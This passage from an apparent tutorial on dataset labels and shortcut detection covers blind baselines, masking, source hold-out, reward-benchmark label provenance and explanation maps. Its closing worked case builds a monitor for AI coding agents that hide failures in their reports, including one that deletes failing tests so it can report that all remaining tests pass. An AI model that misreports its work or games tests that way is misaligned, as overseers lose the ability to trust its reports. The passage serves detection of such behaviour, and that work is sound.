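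A better remedy is to ask annotators to mark every rating they could defend. Suppose they split evenly on whether a reply is rude. Each annotator may have found both answers defensible and picked one arbitrarily, or half may be sure the reply is rude and half sure it isn't. If annotators must choose one answer, the labels look the same in both cases. If they may mark both, everyone does so in the first case and nobody does in the second. A model's answer of "rude" is then acceptable to every annotator in the first case, but to only half of them in the second.

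A reader could defend either "honest" or "deceptive" from the parcel sentence alone, but only one of them is true of the customer. Counting both as correct would hide that the sentence lacks the fact needed to choose between them. Annotators need a separate "cannot tell" option so that the dataset records whether a question has several good answers or one answer that the input doesn't contain.

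## Testing whether something else in the input predicts the label

The row of asterisks above the deceptive messages made the shop's dataset look perfect on every statistic that uses the recorded labels. Finding a proxy like this requires testing what else in the input could predict the label. Most of these tests need only a small model and little computing time, so a developer can run them before paying for the main training run.

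### Models without the essential information

The shop could train a blind baseline, which is a model without the information that the task should require. Its inputs could be features that nobody expects to reveal honesty, such as the message's length, its punctuation or the hour it arrived. On the dataset with asterisks, a model that only counts punctuation marks would be right every time.

*One Perturbation Is Not Enough* (2026) cites two cases where blind baselines matched or beat real systems. In membership inference, a program tries to tell whether a text was in a model's training data. Methods that never query the model beat the best published ones on eight datasets. In the other case, an agent is supposed to explore a simulated building to answer questions about it. Agents that only read the question did as well as those that explored.

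Prompting a model with only the text shows what it can already answer without the image, but not what it could learn from patterns in the questions. To measure that, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, split a benchmark of questions about images or videos into five parts. They trained a small language model on the text of four parts and scored it on the fifth, then repeated this with a different part held out each time until every question had a score.

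| Benchmark | Blind score before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (rooms on video) | 24.7 | 42.7 |
| CV-Bench (objects in images) | 47.3 | 60.3 |
| MMStar (chosen to require vision) | 24.2 | 29.5 |
| MMMU (expert knowledge) | 34.2 | 33.6 |

An ordinary blind test would rate VSI-Bench and MMStar alike, but VSI-Bench has far more patterns for a model to learn. The answer to over half of its counting questions is 2. In CV-Bench, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 depth questions that include them. The procedure took 36 minutes on one GPU for VSI-Bench's 5,130 questions.

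On MMMU, by contrast, training added nothing, yet the much larger GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the image, apparently from what it already knew. Brown and colleagues count this as a shortcut because the benchmark is supposed to test vision. But someone who wants to know how tall a refrigerator is may be happy with an estimate based on typical refrigerators. A strong baseline can therefore rely on legitimate information, and the developer has to decide whether the task allows it.

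*BenchMarker* (2026) reports a similar complication from a test in which language models answered multiple-choice questions using the options alone. When the models later saw the full questions, they did much better on the items they had answered correctly from the options, but slightly worse on the items that the toolkit flagged as containing shortcuts. Treating every correct answer from the options alone as a shortcut would have mixed up these two groups.

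Sometimes a blind baseline succeeds because the label is only a convention. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) examines benchmarks for identifying which step caused an AI agent to fail. On one of them, τ-bench, replaying the run confirmed a decisive step in only 11.1% of failures. In the rest, the label usually marks the point where the agent gave up, so a rule that picks the last step is nearly always right. On the confirmed cases, the best rule based on position performed close to random guessing.

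### What a blind score does not show

A dataset can contain a shortcut to the label even if a blind baseline scores low on it. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) built a version of SNLI, the dataset of premises and hypotheses, with one code word in each sentence. The two words together revealed the label, but neither did so alone. A model that saw both sentences could therefore predict every label without understanding either sentence, while the code word would not help a baseline that saw only one.

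Feng and colleagues found a milder case in the real SNLI. A model given only the hypothesis was right 70.1% of the time. Adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the examples it had been getting wrong. In one of these, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying", and the model correctly marked it as a contradiction once it was also given the word "camera". Feng and colleagues call this an artifact because the word seems useless to a person, but it may be evidence against crying, since people tend to smile for cameras.

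A high score from a model that sees only part of the input doesn't prove that a model trained on the full input ignores the rest. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) took examples that a simple model could answer and edited the context to change the correct label. The hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" originally contradicted a premise about a girl walking an ox in a green field. In the edited premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara. On 300 edited SNLI examples, a model trained on the ordinary data, with its artifacts, averaged 73%. Its lowest score was 42%, on examples whose label changed from neutral to entailment. These results suggest that the model used the context often but not reliably.

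To find out what a trained model relies on, researchers have to change the cue and keep the correct answer the same. Xu and Gao (2026) did this in *Auditing Failure Attribution* with 311 runs of an agent that plays a text game. The benchmark's makers had inserted one error into each run. In 310 runs, the faulty step was also the last one with any written reasoning, so choosing that step was right 99.7% of the time. GPT-4.1 scored 58.8% without training on the labels, and small models fine-tuned on them scored at least 99.7%.

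Xu and Gao then filled the empty reasoning fields after the error with relevant text. GPT-4.1 lost 4 points and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 9, but the models fine-tuned on these labels lost between 31 and 99. The cue was available to every model, but only the fine-tuned ones depended on it. Scores from the original runs could not have distinguished them from models that had found the errors properly.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates both steps. A language model proposes surface cues, each written as a small program, a statistical test keeps those that predict the label, and edits remove each cue while preserving the meaning. Of ten cues in MultiNLI, one older language model relied on nine and another on six. Neither relied on the combination of "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, although that cue multiplied the odds of the label it predicts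 by ten. For film reviews, the model relied on none of the 13 predictive cues tested. These cues were sentiment words, which predict the label because they express the opinion the task is about.

Simple models can also miss complicated proxies. Elangovan, He and colleagues (2023), in *Principles from Clinical Research for NLP Model Generalization*, fitted a small decision tree to the outputs of a larger model that finds interactions between proteins in scientific abstracts. The tree used features such as how close together the protein names were. It agreed with the larger model with a kappa of 0.73, compared with 0.55 for a tree fitted to the true labels, which suggests that the larger model relied on these features even more than the data justified. But this method can only test features that researchers think of. On a second dataset, about proteins and chemicals, the same features explained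 little, so the tree couldn't show whether the model had learned the task or other patterns.

### Covering the relevant part of an image

For images, a developer can cover the part that should matter and see whether a model still works. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) used 93,203 chest X-rays and covered the lungs with a rectangle, because a mask that follows their outline would still reveal their shape. Networks trained on the covered images reached an AUC of 0.74 for pneumonia, while a simple model that received only the patient's birth year, sex and the X-ray's view reached 0.60. Networks trained on whole images did better when the lungs were covered than when only the lungs were visible.

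A model can succeed on masked images without relying on an artifact. An enlarged heart lies partly outside the lungs, and fluid around the lungs can remain visible at the edge of a mask. Sourget and colleagues therefore asked a radiology resident to read the masked images too. Success on pneumonia is harder to explain this way because pneumonia affects the lungs themselves.

The researchers repeated the test on photographs of the retina, where doctors diagnose glaucoma from the optic disc. When a rectangle covered the disc, the AUC was 0.44, no better than chance, while a network that saw only the disc reached 0.78. The signal therefore seems to come from the disc, but the disc can contain a proxy too. When the researchers slightly enlarged the visible area in images from one class only, the AUC rose to 1.0. The network evidently responded to the size of the disc, which is not by itself a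 sign of glaucoma.

### Predicting the source and holding it out

Another cheap test is to train a small model to identify where each case came from, such as the clinic or website. It will often succeed, as it did for the clinics in the knee X-ray study. How much this matters depends on how the labels vary between sources. A model that knows only the source s can reach an accuracy of

Σₛ P(s) · maxᵧ P(y | s),

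where y is the label. Suppose the shop gets 70% of its messages by email, where 90% of customers are honest, and 30% from the website, where 60% are deceptive. Knowing only the source gives 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6, or 81%, compared with 75% for calling everyone honest. If 75% of customers were honest on both routes, the source would add nothing.

If a model can predict the source from the input and the labels vary by source, it could use the source as a proxy, but this doesn't prove that it does. A larger model might identify the source even if a small one can't. The test only works for sources that the dataset records.

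A developer can test for reliance on the source by training on some sources and testing on another. If accuracy falls, the model may have learned patterns specific to the old sources, or the new source may be harder. Moving a few of the new cases into the training data helps distinguish these explanations, as it did for annotators in the question-answering datasets. If accuracy doesn't fall, the model's rule works for the sources tested, but it may rely on a proxy they all share. The shop's original dataset doesn't allow this test because all its deceptive messages come from the website. When label and source match this closely, the only remedy is to collect examples of the missing combinations.

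Researchers should also report scores separately for each source, because an average depends on the mix of sources. Xu and Gao examined a benchmark with 108 inserted errors and 55 natural failures. They compared GPT-4.1 with a word-based classifier that received only one turn of the agent's run at a time.

| Type of failure | Word-based classifier | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted errors | 65.7% | 48.1% |
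| Natural failures | 20.0% | 54.5% |
| All | 50.3% | 50.3% |

The overall tie depends on the benchmark containing about twice as many inserted errors as natural ones. GPT-4.1 is a much better choice for a developer who cares about natural errors.

### Negative controls and shuffled labels

A *negative control label* is one that the input should not be able to predict, like beer drinking in the knee X-rays. It is useful only if the suspected proxy would predict it. Suppose two warehouses pack the shop's orders, and the website sends all its orders to one of them. Customers don't know which warehouse packed their parcel, so a model that can predict the warehouse from their messages must have found a trace of the route, such as the asterisks. If the label had instead been whether the order number was even, the model would have failed to predict it and the asterisks would have gone unnoticed.

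If a model fails to predict a control label, that rules out only proxies related to that label. If it succeeds, the input usually contains a trace of the collection process, but people can be wrong about what an input reveals, as eye doctors were when they thought a retinal image didn't show a patient's sex. If a model predicts the warehouse as well as it predicts honesty, the same trace could explain both scores.

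A model trained and tested on shuffled labels should do no better than one that always gives the most common label. If it does better, there is probably a mistake in the program, such as a feature calculated from the labels. Repeating the shuffle many times also shows how high a model can score by luck on a small dataset. But as with the Chinese ID photos, a full shuffle cannot expose a proxy, because it also breaks the proxy's link to the label.

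A more informative version shuffles labels only among cases from the same source, which preserves the link between source and label but removes any other link between input and label. In the dataset with asterisks, this changes nothing because every website message stays deceptive, and the model still scores 100%. In the example with two mixed sources, a model could reach about 81% on the shuffled labels. If a model trained on the real labels reaches only 83%, it has learned little beyond the source. A score of 95% would mean that it had learned something else, which could still be another proxy.

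### Labels inherited from how an answer was produced

Datasets for testing AI judges and reward models often contain pairs of answers, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". Sometimes nobody compared the two answers, and the labels come from how each was produced. For example, a dataset's maker may have asked one model for a good answer and another for a flawed one. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls such labels *provenance-inherited*. They may all be correct, but the choice of model or prompt also affects an answer's length and style, so a judge could match the labels without assessing quality.

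They propose to measure how much room a dataset leaves for a judge to show anything more. *Validation power* is

VP = a_hum − a_imp,

where a_hum is how well people match the labels (the human ceiling) and a_imp is how well the best blind predictor matches them. If people match 80% of the labels and a model that reads only surface form matches 75%, five points remain. Both numbers have to come from the same task and use the same scale.

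Two systems can have equal scores and succeed on different cases. Xu and Gao found that GPT-4.1 and the word-based classifier were each right on 82 failures, but both were right on only 36 of them. GPT-4.1 was right on 46 of the 81 failures that the classifier missed. Chen and colleagues therefore go too far in saying that when validation power is near zero, a judge's agreement with the labels is uninformative however high it is. Accuracy on the cases that a blind baseline gets wrong is also worth reporting.

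A blind predictor can be given one answer and predict whether it was chosen (single-item mode), or be given both and predict which was chosen (paired mode). Suppose the better answer is always slightly shorter than the other, but some questions need 50 words and others need 500. Comparing the two lengths then gives the label every time, even though the length of a single answer reveals almost nothing about it. The paired result is the relevant one because judges usually compare pairs.

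Chen and colleagues' predictors used only length, counts of features such as punctuation and hedging words, or short strings of characters.

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Kappa, single items | Kappa, pairs | Accuracy, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Human votes | 0.300 | 0.348 | 67.4% |
| RewardBench | Role in the pair | 0.303 | 0.249 | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | Role in the pair | 0.200 | 0.248 | 62.4% |
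| RM-Bench | Role in the pair | 0.221 | 0.095 | 54.7% |

All four results exceed the 50% expected from guessing on pairs, so surface form predicts all four sets of labels to some extent. Chen and colleagues also claim that single-item scores had hidden the problem, but they base this on comparing a kappa of 0.30 with an accuracy of 67.4%, which are on different scales. When both are expressed as kappa, the paired result is higher than the single-item result for two datasets and lower for the other two. They also did not measure human ceilings for these datasets, so none of the figures is a validation power.

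RM-Bench does best because it includes every answer in three styles and compares them in every combination, so style doesn't correlate with quality. MT-Bench's result is harder to interpret. Its voters read the answers, so its labels should depend least on how the answers were produced, yet surface form predicts its labels better than those of any other dataset. People may like long or well-formatted answers for bad reasons, or such answers may be more helpful. For comparison, the same predictors were right on 99.6% of pairs in a dataset some of the researchers had built earlier, where the labels depend entirely on how the text was produced.

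RewardBench shows how correcting for one proxy can create another. According to Chen and colleagues, its makers tried to keep chosen answers no longer than rejected ones, so that preferring longer answers would not raise a model's score. In the released dataset, the chosen answer is longer in 40.3% of pairs, so the constraint does not always hold. Preferring the shorter answer is right on the remaining 59.7%, if ties count as correct, so a reward model biased towards short answers would score above chance.

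Ravuru and Srivastava searched RewardBench 2 for cues that people can name. In its safety questions, an apologetic refusal predicted the label perfectly wherever it occurred. That may be legitimate, since refusing is often the right response to a dangerous request. In the questions about following precise instructions, none of 95 candidate cues reliably predicted the label. They note that these questions could lack surface cues, or the small programs they used to look for cues could be unable to express them.

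### Edits that should and should not change a verdict

Chen and colleagues measure a judge's *invariance*, the share of harmless edits that leave its verdict unchanged, and its *sensitivity*, the share of meaningful edits that change it. They measure both because a judge that gives every answer the same verdict has perfect invariance but is useless.

The researchers tested whether judges notice when a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. For example, an edit might widen the claim "the method may improve performance in this basin" to all basins, or strengthen it by saying that the method "substantially and consistently" improves performance. Harmless edits changed the formatting, the formality or the order of clauses. Three people labelled all 478 pairs without knowing which sentence was the original, and could answer "cannot tell". The researchers kept a type of edit only if the annotators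 agreed at least 75% of the time, and a pair only if the majority confirmed the intended effect.

Seven AI judges averaged 0.945 on invariance and 0.319 on sensitivity, so they missed about two thirds of the changes that people had confirmed. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, detected 56%. The judges detected 45% of strengthened quantifiers, such as "some" becoming "all", but only 21% of deleted hedges.

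The size of the gap depends partly on the method. Each judge gave a graded score, and the researchers chose cut-offs that kept invariance at 0.90 or more. Other cut-offs could make the judges more sensitive and less stable. Most of the judges were also small, cheap models. The annotators couldn't agree on whether the two edits that lengthen a sentence were harmless, so the researchers dropped both. The 0.945 therefore doesn't cover length.

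Chen and colleagues did not carry out several measurements they had planned. They did not test whether telling a model to be accurate makes it narrow its claims while stating them more firmly, although their abstract and conclusion report this effect as a result. They did not measure how much inherited labels inflate a judge's accuracy compared with labels from annotators who don't know how the text was produced. They also did not test whether combining several judges, or asking one judge several times, improves sensitivity.

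### Explanation maps

Developers often look for proxies with *explanation maps*, which show the parts of an input that most affected a model's output. In the COVID-19 X-rays, for example, these maps highlighted the lettering. They work much better when the user already knows what to look for.

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained image models to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. Maps meant to show which parts of an image the model used could reveal the tag in images that contained it, but they were less effective for the blur. Some maps also highlighted a planted signal that the model wasn't using. In a study with 200 people, participants who didn't know about the signals failed to detect them with any of the three explanation methods tested. Only one method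 helped participants who did know. It measures how much a model relies on a concept that the user names in advance, and it worked only for visible signals.

Newer methods can do better on planted shortcuts. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) describes a method for measuring whether the image or the text decided a prediction, which caught every planted image shortcut and 73.8% of the text ones without a false alarm. But the method looks for departures from a model's usual balance between image and text, so it might miss a proxy that is present in nearly every case. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans...* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) found that automatically grouping explanation maps worked poorly when the features were complex or exceptions to the proxy were rare, but that methods that use explanations to correct a model generally did better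 than other corrections. Explanation maps are useful for finding possible proxies to test with edits, but a map that shows no proxy is weak evidence that the model doesn't use one.

### Deciding what to do with a label

A developer needs both the tests from the previous section and the tests for proxies. Expert reviews and matching pairs can show that a fact is missing from the message, but they may not reveal that asterisks predict the label. Blind baselines can reveal this, but they cannot show whether the rest of the message determines the label.

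If a simple model scores nearly as well as the main one, the developer should first collect examples of the combinations that the dataset lacks. Removing the easiest cases is a weaker fix. When Brown and colleagues removed 54% of VSI-Bench's questions this way, a fine-tuned model's score without video fell from 44.7 to 32.0, but its score with video also fell, from 57.1 to 48.7. Once the proxies are under control, the choice depends on what can be determined from the input.

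| What the tests show | What to do |
|---|---|
| The input settles nearly every case, and the model works on new sources | Train on the label |
| Experts can settle cases once they see a fact that is possible to collect | Add that fact to the input and test again |
| The input settles a narrower question than the label's name suggests | Rename the target |
| The input settles some cases but not others | Allow "cannot tell" |
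| No available fact settles the question, and no narrower target would be useful | Abandon the label |

Several of these can apply to the same label. A developer who renames a target also has to change how people use the output, because people who see the renamed score on an old dashboard will still read it as a measure of the original construct.

### A worked case: dishonest progress reports

Suppose a company wants a classifier that reads an AI coding agent's final report and labels it "honest" or "dishonest". It has 2,000 reports from ordinary runs, which it labels honest, and 2,000 from runs where the prompt told the agent to hide any failures, which it labels dishonest. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

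The company would call a report dishonest if it contains a claim that the agent believes is false. The label records only which prompt the agent received. Some agents told to hide failures had none to hide, so their reports are labeled dishonest even though they are sincere and true.

Next, the company looks for two cases with the same input. Two reports consist of the sentence "All 42 tests pass." In one run the tests did pass, and in the other the agent saw two of them fail. The report alone therefore doesn't determine the label. Engineers then read 200 reports and answer "cannot tell" for 160. Given the log of commands and results, they can tell whether the claims were true in 130 of those 160. The company can save this log for every run, so it adds the log to the input.

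Simple models reveal a second problem. Always giving the same answer would be right on 50% of the reports, but a model that uses only the report's length is right on 74%, and one that uses only how often each word appears is right on 93%. The prompt that asked the agents to conceal things also made them write longer and more cheerful summaries. Each label comes from only one kind of run, so the company cannot hold out a source, and shuffling labels within each source changes nothing. The company stops using these 4,000 reports.

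The company collects 3,000 new runs, all with the same ordinary prompt, on tasks hard enough that agents often fail. Engineers compare each report with its log. They can see when a claim is false but not whether the agent knew, since an agent that misreads a long log may sincerely report a success. The company therefore renames the target "report contradicts the log". For 8% of the runs, the engineers choose "cannot tell", usually because the log is incomplete or because the report includes a claim that no command tested, such as that the code is now easier to maintain.

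The company repeats its tests on the runs that the engineers could settle, 30% of which contain a contradiction.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Always answering "no contradiction" | 70% correct |
| Word counts from the report alone | 73% correct |
| Model with the report and the log | 91% correct |
| The same model on an agent absent from its training data | 86% correct |
| Changing a result that the report mentions from "pass" to "fail" | Verdict changes in 88% of cases |
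| Changing only the times in the log | Verdict changes in 3% of cases |

The report's wording predicts little about the new label, and the model works on an unfamiliar agent and responds to the line that should matter. The company drops the label "dishonest" because neither the report nor the log shows what the agent believed. It trains on the new label instead and has an engineer check each report the model flags.

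The new label still misses some misleading reports. An agent can delete the failing tests and then truthfully report that all the remaining tests pass, which doesn't contradict the log. But the deletion is in the log, so the company adds a separate label for runs in which the agent removed a test.
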